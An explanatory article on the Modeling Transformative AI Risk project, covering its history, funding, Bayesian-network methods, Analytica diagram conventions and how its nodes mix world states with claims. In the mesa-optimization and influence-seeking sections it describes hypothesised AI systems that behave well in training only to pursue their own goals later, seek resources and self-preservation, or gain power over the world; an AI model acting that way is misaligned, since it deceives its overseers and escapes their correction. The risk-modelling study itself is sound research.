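# The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project: claims and events in one model

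## What is the Modeling Transformative AI Risk project?

The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR) was an attempt to draw the debate over catastrophic risk from advanced artificial intelligence as one network of nodes and arrows, and to calculate with it. Each node is a variable, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first affects the probability of the second. Some nodes stand for things in the world, such as the computing power that money can buy in a given year. Others stand for claims people make when arguing about AI, such as the claim that the human brain runs one simple algorithm. Between 2021 and 2023, the project's members published eight online posts, a long report and a small numerical model.

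"Transformative AI" means AI with a very large effect on the world, whether through destruction or very rapid economic growth. The project mostly worked with a narrower idea, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which means machines that can do, or quickly learn to do, almost all economically relevant information-processing tasks that humans do. The team treated HLMI as the forerunner and a likely cause of transformative AI.

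Many writers have argued that such machines could cause a catastrophe, but they start from different premises. For example, they disagree about whether HLMI would behave as an agent with goals of its own, which affects how plausible it is that the machine would try to rewrite itself or design a successor. They also disagree about whether either is possible. That partly determines how fast machine abilities could grow, which affects the chance of a catastrophe. Two people can argue about that chance for a long time without noticing that they disagree about whether HLMI would have its own goals.

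They can also mistake the kind of disagreement they are having. David Manheim, one of the project's leaders, distinguished two kinds in *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, the last of the eight posts. Some people disagree about fundamentals. For example, one thinks AI will do what its makers intend by default, while another thinks hardly any possible AI would. Others understand the problem in the same way but disagree about a number, such as the year AI will surpass humans.

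The project calls a question that divides people in this way a "crux". Aryeh Englander, another of the leaders, gave a precise definition in a 2024 forum post, *List your AI X-Risk cruxes!*. A proposition is a crux for someone who gives it a 5% to 95% chance of being true, and whose estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe would shift by at least 5% depending on whether it is true. By this definition, cruxes vary from person to person. If someone is certain that powerful machines will seek power, that proposition is not a crux for them, however much the whole argument depends on it.

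### The 2019 diagram

MTAIR grew out of a diagram that Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published in 2019 with a written commentary, *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to reliably do what its overseer intends, or at least try to. Cottier and Shah thought the field had plenty of arguments for AI risk but too little analysis of why a person would favour one over another. They hoped a diagram of the key hypotheses would help researchers find their disagreements and discuss them more productively.

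The commentary covers fifteen hypotheses, each phrased as a question. Several are about agency, such as whether the first AI of general human ability will be best understood as a single goal-directed agent or whether people will instead build a broad collection of specialised services, and whether an agent could arise by accident. Others are about pace, such as whether abilities will jump suddenly on the way to human level, or after it, and whether current machine learning techniques will scale that far. The rest are mostly about safety and failure, including whether alignment needs a much deeper understanding of intelligence, and whether disaster would come as one failure that nobody could recognise in advance or as small problems that pile up.

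The diagram shows how claims are linked, which a list would not. For example, it connects corrigibility to the pace of AI progress. A corrigible system, as Cottier and Shah used the term, tries to help its overseer and tends to correct errors in its own alignment. Some researchers would learn how to build one by trial and error. That takes plenty of time, so anyone who adopts this plan has to believe that AI ability won't jump suddenly. Two people who argue about the method may therefore disagree about how fast AI will improve.

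Cottier and Shah deliberately left out premises that seemed important but uncontroversial among AI safety researchers, such as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. They kept to ideas closely connected with AI systems that work against humans, and to ideas that someone had explained well enough to seem plausible. They also warned that the arrows show flows of evidence or loose relations, not logical implications. A commenter pointed out that this scope excludes deliberate misuse of AI, the ways AI might increase other risks such as nuclear war, and non-technical questions such as whether AI researchers will be careful by default.

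Another exchange in those comments shows a weakness of informal diagrams. A reader asked why an arrow ran from goal-directed AI to a scenario in which machines outcompete humans economically. One of the authors replied that some months had passed and he was no longer sure of the original reason, though he could reconstruct a likely one. The reader had proposed a different arrow, but the author thought that connection was too weak for the diagram's "clutter budget".

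### People, money and publications

MTAIR aimed to extend this diagram with more hypotheses and newer research, and to turn it into software that could hold probabilities. It began at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) under the title "AI Forecasting: What Could Possibly Go Wrong?". Englander, who worked at APL, led the project with Manheim and Daniel Eth, who was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The original team included six more APL staff. Seven other people joined from outside, including Cottier, Sammy Martin and Issa Rice, and Shah gave feedback.

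APL paid for one year, during which the outside members worked as volunteers, and then declined to pay for a second. Manheim turned to the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement, which gave $80,000 in 2021. In the grant report, *May 2021* (2021), the fund manager who explained the decision wrote that he trusted Manheim's judgment and thought the group promising, but found the project "quite high-level and vague" and was wary of a loosely focused proposal for so large a team. His best guess was that the grant would give promising researchers time to think about AI risk. Eth, a guest manager at the fund that round, took no part in the vote. The Future of Humanity Institute paid for Eth's work on the project, and the Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy later gave Englander a grant.

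The team planned two phases. It would first draw a qualitative map of the hypotheses, the research and governance agendas that depend on them, and the catastrophes they might lead to, then turn the map into a quantitative model. Experts would supply probabilities and their views on the model's structure, and users could replace these with their own. The software would then compute, for example, the chance that transformative AI arrives by a given date, or that a given safety approach prevents a catastrophe.

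The team finished a version of the first phase. The introductory post appeared on 16 August 2021. In the index page for the series, *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, Manheim (2021) described the posts as a preliminary model and asked readers for criticism. Six posts covered parts of the map: analogies and prior beliefs about intelligence, paths to HLMI, the speed of progress after it, AI systems that develop their own goals in training, safety research, and ways HLMI could fail. In June 2022, seven members, including all three leaders, gathered the material into *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), a summary report that follows much the same order and describes a first software version that accepts probabilities as input.

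The second phase made much less progress. In a comment under one of the 2021 posts, Englander wrote that the team had built a dashboard where users could enter their own numbers and see updated results, but had not yet shown it. He added that the team had not done much of the quantitative work or formally collected expert judgments. Manheim's post on collecting such judgments described methods the team had tried only on its own members.

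In August 2023, *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (Martin, Chrisman and Englander, 2023) introduced a model with numbers. This model was different from the large 2021 map and smaller, with roughly 150 objects. The paper presented it as part of MTAIR and as building on the map, but its core comes from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who divided the argument for catastrophe into six propositions. Lonnie Chrisman is the chief technology officer of Lumina, which makes Analytica, the software the team used to draw all its diagrams. The 2021 map appears never to have received a full set of expert numbers.

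The project seems to have stopped after that without an announcement. The company's undated Analytica case study, *Could humans lose control over advanced AI?*, describes the second phase as "now underway", with Englander, Chrisman and Lumina's chief executive, Max Henrion, working on it. But in May 2024 Englander wrote in *Some "meta-cruxes" for AI x-risk debates* that he had paused his doctoral research on these questions because his grant had run out. Englander's forum posts up to September 2024 include no further MTAIR model, and Martin has described himself as "formerly of the MTAIR project".

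Meyer took up the idea in a 2025 thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, building a system called AMTAIR that uses language models to extract probabilistic networks from written arguments about AI risk. In the preface, he credited the MTAIR team with proving that such modelling could be done by hand, though laboriously. Others still see the gap that MTAIR was meant to fill. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, describes most work on catastrophic AI risk as qualitative, with uncertainty usually conveyed through narrative and scenarios instead of explicit probabilities.

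### The tools behind the model

MTAIR borrowed from several kinds of diagram that look alike but mean different things. The simplest, the argument map, shows which statements support or undermine others. In one MTAIR example, an arrow runs from recent progress in machine learning to the claim that further gains in intelligence are easy to make. The 2019 diagram is close to an argument map and can't be used for calculations.

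A modeller usually needs a directed acyclic graph to do calculations, meaning a set of nodes joined by one-way arrows in which no path leads back to its starting point. The graph can have an arrow from hardware progress to HLMI and another from HLMI to economic growth, but a third from growth back to hardware progress would create a loop. A modeller who believes in that feedback has to split hardware progress into two nodes, one for before HLMI and one for after.

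The numbers on such a graph are conditional probabilities. The probability of A given B is the probability that both are true divided by the probability that B is true:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

As an invented example, suppose the chance of a very fast takeoff (a rapid rise from human-level ability to far beyond it) is 0.4 if HLMI can improve its own design and 0.1 if it cannot.

A Bayesian network is a directed acyclic graph in which every node has probabilities of this kind, one for each combination of values of the nodes that point to it. Multiplying the probabilities that apply at each node gives the probability of any complete state of the network. In the example, if the probability that HLMI can improve itself is 0.5, the probability of a fast takeoff is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25. The network can also be used to reason against the direction of the arrow. If a fast takeoff were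 observed, the probability that HLMI can improve itself would rise from 0.5 to (0.5 × 0.4) / 0.25 = 0.8.

An arrow in a causal model means that changing the first variable would change the second, which an arrow in a Bayesian network need not mean. For example, if AI researchers predict early HLMI in a survey, that is a reason to expect HLMI sooner, so a Bayesian network may have an arrow between the survey and HLMI. But changing their answers would not delay HLMI. The MTAIR team said its map was not a causal model as such, although some of its arrows do represent causes.

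An influence diagram also shows what somebody can choose and what they care about. In MTAIR's overview diagram, for example, one node represents the decision about which kind of safety research to fund. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) had already combined influence diagrams with fault trees, which show the combinations of events that lead to a failure, to map routes to catastrophe and the interventions that might block them. That model used only true-or-false variables because its creators thought many of the quantities were too uncertain to estimate without much more research. Analytica's makers use "influence diagram" more loosely, for any diagram of variables and the influences between them.

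The last tool is Monte Carlo simulation. The software draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. If a catastrophe occurs in 900 of 10,000 runs, the estimated probability is 9%. The estimate has a small random error because the number of runs is finite, which is why the curves in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* have small squiggles.

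### How to read an Analytica diagram

MTAIR's diagrams follow Analytica's conventions, with a few added by the team. An oval or a rounded rectangle with a thin outline is a variable, which can be a hypothesis, a crux or some other quantity. A rounded rectangle with a bold outline is a module, a smaller model with its own nodes and arrows. Most boxes on the top-level diagram are modules, which readers can open to see the contents. Colour has no formal meaning in the software, but in the overview the team used blue on the left for inputs such as hardware progress, orange in the middle for debates, green for safety research, and red at the bottom right for final outcomes.

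Small square nodes stand for AND, OR and NOT. In a simplified case, people might avoid misaligned HLMI either by aligning it before they switch it on or by correcting it afterwards. An OR node would combine these two possibilities, and a NOT node after it would represent the failure to avoid misaligned HLMI. Analytica can combine variables in many other ways that are hard to show in a diagram, so a reader has to open the node's definition to see them.

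The 2023 model also uses hatched nodes without a definition to record considerations that a user should keep in mind. The dashed arrows from these nodes do not affect the calculation.

An alias is a copy of a node from elsewhere in the model, and Analytica shows its name in italics. In large diagrams, the team used aliases to show a variable next to the things it affects without drawing a line across the whole page. Similarly, a small arrowhead that enters or leaves a node, with nothing visible at its other end, marks a connection to a node outside the current view.

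Aliases also explain why some pairs of modules have an arrow that points both ways, even though the model is acyclic. Suppose variable A, in Module 1, influences variable B, in Module 2. Analytica draws an arrow from Module 1 to Module 2. If the team has also placed an alias of B inside Module 1, so that readers there can see what A influences, Analytica adds an arrowhead pointing back to Module 1, because it uses the same symbol for "influences" and "contains an alias from". The influence still runs only from A to B, but to check this, a reader has to open the modules and follow the arrows between the variables.

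## Which nodes describe the world, and which describe claims about it?

MTAIR used the same kind of arrow for several different relations, so a reader who knows which two variables an arrow connects still has to work out what the arrow means. MTAIR also used the same kind of oval for things as different as the price of computing power and the strength of an argument.

### What an arrow means

The team defined an arrow from one node to another to mean that learning something about the first should change the probability of the second. These are inference arrows, as opposed to causal arrows, which mean that changing the first node would change the second. The team wrote that its arrows follow the direction of inference, whatever the underlying causes, and that the map includes causal relationships only where knowing about a cause helps to estimate a probability.

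Many of the arrows fit both definitions. For example, the map calculates the computing power available to an HLMI project by dividing the project's budget by the price of computing power. Someone who learns that the budget is twice as large as they thought should double their estimate of the available computing power. And if a company doubles its budget, it can buy twice as much computing power.

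Other arrows run from effect to cause. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, the fourth of the eight posts, covers a module about whether AI ability will jump suddenly around HLMI. The answer partly depends on how many fundamental breakthroughs researchers still have to make. If only a few remain, the last one covers a large part of the distance, and ability may jump when it comes. An arrow runs from the date of HLMI to the number of breakthroughs, because an early date implies that few remain and a late date may imply more. The causation runs the other way, since the need for breakthroughs is one reason HLMI takes time. The team told readers that it was fine if this logic felt "backwards".

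Under probability theory, the arrow can point either way. Suppose, as an invented example, that there is an even chance that few breakthroughs remain, and that HLMI arrives early with probability 0.6 if few remain and 0.2 if many do. The probability of an early arrival is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. To reverse the arrow, a modeller can start with this 0.4 and then specify the probability that few breakthroughs remain, which is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 if HLMI arrives early and 0.2 / 0.6 = 0.33 if it arrives late. Both versions assign the same probability to every combination, such as 0.3 to "few breakthroughs and early arrival", so no observation could favour either one.

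Reading an arrow as evidence and reading it as a cause lead to different predictions only when somebody intervenes. The model has an arrow from the date of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to the number of breakthroughs HLMI requires. If governments delayed HLMI by restricting large data centres, that number would not go up, but a reader who took the arrow for a cause would expect it to. Needing more breakthroughs would delay HLMI, but because the graph has no loops, the team could not also draw an arrow from the number of breakthroughs to the date.

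The arrows in Cottier and Shah's 2019 diagram had an even looser meaning. Some were labelled "Yes", "No" or "Defer", with a line of reasoning beside the label, and *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* warned readers not to follow them blindly. The boxes contained research approaches and scenarios as well as hypotheses. An arrow from a hypothesis to an approach means that anyone who accepts the hypothesis has a reason to favour the approach. An approach can also support a hypothesis. Cottier and Shah noted that anyone who wants to build safe AI by scaling up current machine learning should believe that current methods will scale that far, and that each workable approach of this kind is in turn some evidence that they will. This circular support is harmless in a discussion, but a Bayesian network cannot contain cycles.

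A research approach is neither true nor false, so it can't have a probability. MTAIR therefore replaced approaches with propositions about their success. For example, its map has a node called "IDA research successful" for iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), a proposal for building a strong aligned system in steps out of weaker aligned ones.

Even the "soft relations" in the 2019 diagram included causal ones. Cottier had to reconstruct the purpose of the arrow from goal-directed AI to economic competition. His explanation was that goal-directedness enables or worsens competition between AI systems and humans. The diagram doesn't distinguish this causal arrow from one that only represents evidence.

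### Three tests for a node

A world-state node stands for an event, condition or quantity in the world. A claim node stands for a proposition that people use as a reason for believing something else, or for the strength of such a reason. The MTAIR team did not label its nodes this way, but three questions help a great deal in sorting them.

A node with a date is nearly always a world-state node. For example, the price of computing power changes from year to year, and HLMI will arrive in some year or never. If a node has no date, it could describe either the world or a claim about it, since lasting facts about nature, such as an upper limit to intelligence (if there is one), hold in every year.

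One test is whether anyone could change what the node describes. A government can raise the budget of an HLMI project, but nobody can change how uniform the human neocortex is (the outer layer of the brain, which handles much of perception and thought). Scientists can study it, but that only changes what people know. Some things that happened at a particular time can't be changed either, such as how fast intelligence rose during human evolution.

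One way to tell the two kinds of node apart is to ask whether what a node describes would exist if nobody were arguing. The neocortex would have the same structure if nobody had ever mentioned it in a debate about AI. But the strength of an argument and the weight a modeller puts on one forecasting method over another would not exist without the argument.

The results below come from applying the tests to nodes from across the map. The categories are not the team's, and some node names are shortened or simplified.

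| Node | Part of the map | What kind of thing it is | Has a date? | Open to action? | Exists without a debate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | Hardware Progression | Physical and economic quantity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| HLMI by year X | AI Progression & Requirements | Dated event | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Environments rarely select for general intelligence | AI Progression & Requirements | Lasting fact about nature | No | No | Yes |
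| Weights on forecasting methods | AI Progression & Requirements | Trust in a method | No | No | No |
| Upper limit to intelligence | Analogies and General Priors | Lasting fact about nature | No | No | Yes |
| Human neocortex is uniform | Analogies and General Priors | Evidence from another domain | No | No | Yes |
| Small human genome suggests simple brain design | Analogies and General Priors | Strength of an argument | No | No | No |
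| Large capability gain to HLMI | Discontinuity | Dated event | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Hardware improvements become much harder | Intelligence Explosion | Lasting fact about technology | No | No | Yes |
| Economic growth rate after HLMI | Takeoff Speed | Economic quantity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Major AI innovations stay secret | HLMI is Distributed | Social condition | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training task is generic | Mesa-Optimization | Developers' choice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
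| Effect of research on short-sighted AI systems | Mesa-Optimization | Effect of research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| IDA research sufficient by year X | Safety research | Dated event | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| HLMI is incorrigible | Incorrigibility | Condition of a machine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Governing systems stop a project from amassing power | Decisive Strategic Advantage | Social condition | Yes | Yes | Yes |
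| Measure-based arguments apply to HLMI | Influence-Seeking Behaviour | Strength of an argument | No | No | No |
| Misaligned project gains power over the whole world | Catastrophically Misaligned HLMI | End state | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Slow-rolling catastrophe | Loss of Control | End state | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The tests sort nodes by what they are about, which doesn't always determine how the map uses them. The neocortex row has the same answers as the row for the upper limit to intelligence, but the map uses the two differently. An upper limit would directly restrict what machines could become. The neocortex is in the map only because it might resemble something about AI, which makes it a claim node even though its subject is a physical organ.

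The two kinds of node are spread unevenly across the map. Hardware Progression consists almost entirely of quantities and events, while Analogies and General Priors is mostly evidence and argument. The strength of the measure-based arguments enters the calculation very late, only a few steps before the catastrophe. It bears on whether HLMI will seek influence, which bears on whether a project that could take over the world would choose to.

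### Is HLMI agent-like?

Whether HLMI will be agent-like, in the sense of pursuing goals of its own, looks like a plain fact about a machine. It will be settled once somebody builds the machine, and people can influence it. Cottier and Shah listed reasons why developers might build agents: agents may be more efficient or easier to think about, or people may simply want to build something humanlike. Developers might also decide that agents are too risky and settle for a collection of specialised services. These incentives would cause the outcome in the ordinary sense of the word.

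It is harder to say whether the property would exist without a debate. The 2019 diagram included the question of whether such a machine would be "most effectively modelled" as an agent. How well a model works depends partly on who uses it and for what purpose. Some researchers think the idea of agency is too unclear at present, and that people should put off the question until they understand agency better.

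The definition affects the arrows too. In MTAIR's map, agent-like HLMI is more likely to show influence-seeking behaviour, meaning it tends to become better at manipulating people or to gather resources for that purpose. Cottier and Shah characterised goal-directed behaviour partly by the acquisition of power and resources. If a modeller used their definition here, part of this arrow would be true by definition, and that part would represent neither causation nor evidence.

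If "agent-like" is defined without reference to power, "HLMI is agent-like" is a world-state node and a possible cause. A nearby node in the map, for a measure-based argument, is a claim node. Both bear on whether the instrumental convergence thesis applies to HLMI. The thesis is that capable, rational agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as gaining resources and preserving themselves. A measure-based argument might say that a large fraction of possible agents with certain properties would behave this way. A developer who builds a system without goals of its own makes influence-seeking less likely, while a philosopher who finds a flaw in the measure-based argument changes only how likely people should think it is.

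### Are marginal intelligence improvements difficult?

The node "Marginal intelligence improvements are difficult at HLMI" means that, around the human level, each further gain in intelligence takes a lot of work. If true, this is a lasting fact that nobody can change. But the team arrived at the node by analysing arguments, after noticing that writers tended to go straight from an analogy, such as human evolution, to a forecast about takeoff, leaving a belief in between unstated. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a sudden takeoff, and Paul Christiano, who expects a continuous one, interpret human evolution differently and make different forecasts. The team treated the missing step in each case as a belief about how hard further improvements are. The node describes the world, but it is in the map because it connects parts of other people's reasoning.

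The arrows out of this node are of both kinds. If improvements really are hard, that difficulty will help slow AI's progress after HLMI. The node also affects the weights given to five rival estimates of the computing power needed to train HLMI. If improvements are easy, the lower estimates get more weight. In this second role, the node is a reason for trusting one estimate more than another.

It is also somewhat unclear what the node measures. In comments published with *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, the team acknowledged that it had used "intelligence" and "capability" interchangeably and had assumed that AI's practical impact grows roughly in step with them, although no single variable captures all these ideas. Its example was a future language model whose accuracy on a test rises from 99% to 99.9% when developers give it ten times the computing power. The model's error rate would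 follow the existing trend. But its economic usefulness would jump if the larger model could plan a year ahead instead of a day, and so run companies, while the smaller one could do little more than write news articles. Two people could therefore agree about everything these models can do and still disagree about whether the gain was sudden.

A reader found a similar problem in a related node, the claim that machine learning exhibits easy marginal improvements. The reader asked whether this meant today's algorithms or whichever ones eventually run HLMI. Someone who thinks one great insight is still missing would call today's methods a dead end, but might well expect a fast takeoff once it arrives. In the diagram, their "no" about current methods would count against the fast takeoff they expect. The team replied that a single big breakthrough is only one way improvements could be easy, since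 a minor change to a training procedure might also produce a large jump. They added that later parts of the map deal with these routes separately.

### The argument for mesa-optimization

*Modeling Risks from Learned Optimization*, the fifth post, includes a node named "Argument for mesa-optimization". A mesa-optimizer is a learned algorithm that is itself an optimizer, which means it searches for ways to achieve an objective. The risk is that this objective may differ from the one its developers used in training. In the post's example, an algorithm learns to get through mazes in which every door is red, including the exit. It may become very good at finding the next red door rather than the way out.

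Judging by its name, this is a claim node that fails all three tests, but its three inputs are about the training of AI systems: whether mesa-optimizers are more efficient than algorithms tuned to particular tasks, whether the training task is generic, and which kinds of algorithm the training process tends to find. A developer can choose a generic task, such as predicting the next word in a huge collection of text, or a specific one, such as solving maths problems. The team thought that if mesa-optimizers generalise better than other algorithms, a generic task would favour them. If so, a developer who switched from text to maths problems would make a mesa-optimizer less likely, and the effect would pass through a node named after an argument.

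The node's name seems to record where the evidence comes from. The node holds reasoning from first principles, while a separate branch holds analogies with current machine learning, firms in an economy, and humans as products of natural selection. Changing how firms behave would not affect HLMI, so the arrow from that analogy is purely an inference arrow. The team could have called the first-principles node "Training conditions favour mesa-optimization", which would have shown readers that its branch contains causes without changing the calculation.

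Elsewhere in the module, the team turned an argument into a quantity. A deceptive mesa-optimizer behaves well in training only so that it can pursue its own objective later. Almost any objective could give it a reason to do this, whereas a corrigible mesa-optimizer must refer to exactly what its developers want. This suggests there are many more ways to be deceptive than to be corrigible, so the map has a node for the relative number of ways to get each kind. In another module, the measure-based arguments about influence-seeking also depend on counting possible agents, but the node there stands for an argument with some degree of strength.

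### What a node is about and how the map uses it

What a node is about is a separate question from how it bears on the nodes its arrows point to. The uniformity of the neocortex is a fact about the world, but in the map it serves only as evidence, because rearranging every human neocortex would not make machine intelligence any easier to improve.

A single node can also be evidence in one place and a cause in another. The date of HLMI is evidence about how many breakthroughs remain. It also affects whether safety research succeeds in the map, which compares the date of HLMI with the date by which researchers will have done enough work on IDA. This second relation is causal, because researchers would have longer to finish if HLMI came later. Labelling the date as a world-state node would be correct, but the arrows would also need labels to show this difference.

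Some nodes represent claims about causes rather than causes themselves, such as the claim that hardware progress is the main driver of algorithmic progress. A causal diagram would express this as an arrow from hardware to algorithms. MTAIR made it a node because people disagree about it, and used the node to choose between two projections. The map projects algorithmic progress from the growth of computing power if the claim is true, and from the passage of time if it is false. If someone is 70% sure of the claim, the software uses the hardware projection in about 70% of its runs.

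Another node of this sort is the claim that, if HLMI were close, AI would already be causing more disruption. People who accept it can treat a lack of disruption as evidence against a very early date. The map makes this claim less likely if a sudden jump in AI research is more likely, since HLMI could then appear with little warning. In this part of the map, the possibility of a jump changes how much people can conclude from a lack of disruption, not when HLMI arrives.

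### The case for one joint distribution

These switches show an advantage of mixing disputed claims with events. The network can represent several theories of how AI will develop, with a probability for each, whereas a causal diagram with fixed arrows represents only one.

Probability theory allows claims and events in the same model. If a probability is one person's credence (a degree of belief from 0 to 1), that person can assign one to any proposition that is either true or false, whether it is about next year's chip prices or the structure of the brain. For a set of propositions, the person can in principle list every combination of true and false and give each one a number. The beliefs are coherent if none of the numbers is negative and they add up to 1. The full list is called a joint distribution, and a Bayesian network is a compact way to write it down. Twenty true-or-false nodes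 have 1,048,576 combinations, but if no node has more than three arrows coming in, 160 numbers are enough to specify the whole distribution.

Manheim comes close to making this case in *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*. He wrote that in a field without disputes about structure, modellers could ask experts to correct a graph until it represented the joint distribution of their views, and then ask for the numbers. The future of AI does involve such disputes. But people who make decisions about it already rely on probabilities, even if they never state them, and an unresolved debate is a form of uncertainty they arguably ought to take into account. The project therefore intended, by default, to represent both structural debates and numerical estimates as probabilities.

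Manheim wanted to extend this to what he called "meta-uncertainties", which don't correspond to any particular question about AI in the model but which a rational decision-maker should still consider. They include how reliable long-term forecasting is, and whether the team got the model's structure wrong or chose the wrong comparable cases. Someone who thinks long-term forecasts are very unreliable could use such a node to lower their confidence in all the model's conclusions. He also mentioned other ways to represent this kind of doubt, such as imprecise probabilities, which can give a range instead of a single number. The team had not settled on a method, but for simplicity it expected to use distributions over probabilities.

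All this works only if each node stands for something that can be true or false, and some of MTAIR's nodes do not. The map estimates the date of HLMI by taking a weighted average of three methods: an inside view based on the steps along specific technical paths, an outside view based on comparisons with other great developments, and extrapolation from trends in AI progress and automation. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the methods give probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5 that HLMI arrives by some year, the combined probability is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.49. Two methods can both be roughly right, or all three can be wrong, so the weights are not the probabilities that each method is right. To treat them as probabilities, a modeller would have to restate them, for example as the probability that each method will give the best forecast.

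The weights also caused a practical problem. In each Monte Carlo run, the software picks a forecasting method at random, with higher-weighted methods picked more often. The inside view gives both a date and a type of HLMI, such as one based on deep learning or a simulation of a human brain, but the other methods give only a date. Later parts of the map depend on the type because it affects, for instance, whether the system could contain a mesa-optimizer. With the weights above, half of the runs would use a method that gives no type. The team asked readers how to fill this gap.

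Arguments that depend on logic or mathematics raise a further difficulty, because standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1. If a counting argument is valid, a perfectly coherent person would already be certain that it is, not 60% sure. Real people are often unsure whether an argument is valid, so a model of their beliefs has to allow for that uncertainty, but then the usual proof that their probabilities are coherent no longer quite applies. The problem is smaller for a node such as "Measure-based arguments apply to HLMI" if a modeller takes it to be about the machine, namely whether developers will end up with something like a typical member of the set of possible agents. A credence of 60% makes sense there because that is a question of fact.

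### What readers lose without labels

MTAIR's diagrams don't mark what kind each node or arrow is, so readers can't easily tell what they would have to do to settle a question. For the neocortex, they could look up the neuroscience. For the date of HLMI, they can collect forecasts and wait. A measure-based argument requires careful thought about which agents to count, and "HLMI is agent-like" needs a definition before anyone can gather evidence. A node's name sometimes gives a hint, as "by year X" or "suggests" does, but it can also mislead, as "Argument for mesa-optimization" does.

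Missing arrows also become hard to interpret. In a Bayesian network, a missing arrow between two nodes means that, once the right other nodes are known, learning about one gives no further information about the other. In a causal diagram, it means that neither node directly affects the other. In the 2019 diagram, it could simply mean that there was no room. In 2021, a reader who had started to rebuild the diagram in software for belief networks found that it had no arrow from "ML scales to AGI" to "Many powerful AIs", and none from the growth of AI services to the plan of correcting course as AI develops, even though better tools would presumably help with that plan. The reader wanted to assign numbers to the diagram, which would have made every missing arrow a claim of independence that Cottier and Shah may never have intended.

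The loss is greatest for anyone using the model to choose an action. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* offered it as a possible aid to planning and decisions. A planner who traces arrows back from a catastrophe will reach research programmes and budgets, which people can change, but also the human genome and the weights on forecasting methods. Changing those weights could lower the calculated risk without making anyone safer.

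Later work has kept the ambiguity. Meyer's system turns arguments into "hierarchical causal structures" and uses the resulting network to evaluate policies. But an argument's structure shows which statements support which others, and one statement often supports another without describing its cause. For example, an essay might argue that a company must be close to HLMI because it has stopped publishing its research. If the system recorded this reason as a cause, a policy-maker could conclude that forcing the company to publish would slow its progress toward HLMI.

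## How does the model turn arguments by analogy into probabilities?

Nobody has built HLMI, so people who argue about how easy it would be to improve usually reason from something similar, such as the human brain or today's machine learning. MTAIR collected these arguments in a module called Analogies and General Priors on Intelligence, one of the map's starting points. The team combined them with a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical method best known from spam filters.

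### Five areas of evidence

The arguments from human evolution start with how quickly hominins, the species more closely related to modern humans than to chimpanzees, became intelligent. Most people assume that hominins gained intelligence much faster than earlier primates had. If natural selection favoured intelligence about as strongly as before, this speed suggests that further gains were not getting much harder. But if selection for intelligence suddenly became far stronger, gains could have come quickly even while getting harder. The module has one node for the strength of selection and another for whether intelligence accelerated on the way to *Homo sapiens*.

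In the machine learning area, one node is based on Yudkowsky's reaction to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. GPT-3 could write a working app from a short prompt without being programmed with any knowledge of how to write apps. The team took this as an argument that abilities grow quickly with more computing power or minor changes to the algorithm. Another node represents the broader claim that machine learning's success shows that general intelligence needs simpler algorithms than people thought. The economist Robin Hanson supplied a test that could provide evidence against easy improvement. If machine learning advanced in leaps, a few breakthrough papers should receive an unusually large share of the field's citations. If they don't, improvements are probably hard.

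Human culture gives a different kind of argument, about organisation. Yudkowsky argued that the scientific method was a single insight that suddenly gave people much more control over nature, and that AI systems may have similar breakthroughs. Human researchers also must communicate in slow, imprecise language, and a large organisation is not proportionately more intelligent than its members. An AI might avoid these losses. But the team noted that this could also count against easy gains at HLMI, because even early, fairly unintelligent AI systems don't have these human limits, so AI may already have gained this benefit before HLMI arrives.

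The main argument from the history of AI is the "bitter lesson" of 2019, that over 70 years of research, general methods that exploit more computing power have beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem. In computer chess, for example, programs that searched through huge numbers of moves did best. This argument is the closest the module comes to an outside view, an approach that returns in the 2023 model.

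The last area is the brain. Yudkowsky argued that the human genome is too small to describe a complicated brain design. A reader replied that genome size limits complexity, but that the limit may be high because much of the information comes from the environment. Other nodes cover the neocortex and the variation between people. If John von Neumann had the same basic brain design as everyone else, small differences can apparently produce large gains. Stimulants also sometimes improve thinking, which would be surprising if the brain were already as good as small changes could make it.

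### General priors and the four outputs

The general priors are beliefs about intelligence that people hold before looking at any of the five areas. They include beliefs about whether "general intelligence" is a coherent idea and whether it makes sense to rank animal species by it. Someone who thinks a mind is a set of parts specialised for particular problems will doubt that anyone can simply increase intelligence.

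The module passes four results to the rest of the map:

- whether further gains in intelligence are difficult around HLMI;
- whether they become much more difficult beyond it;
- whether intelligence has an upper limit not far above the human level;
- whether the main obstacle to further gains is the intelligence of existing systems or something external, such as waiting for experiments.

The team defined "much more difficult" as difficulty that rises exponentially or faster. *Why do People Think Intelligence Will be "Easy"?*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, sets the threshold elsewhere, counting improvement as easy if the returns on further investment do not diminish, or diminish at less than a linear rate. Its author expected them to diminish faster. Someone who thinks, for example, that difficulty grows with the square of the level reached could agree with the author and still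 answer "no" to MTAIR's question.

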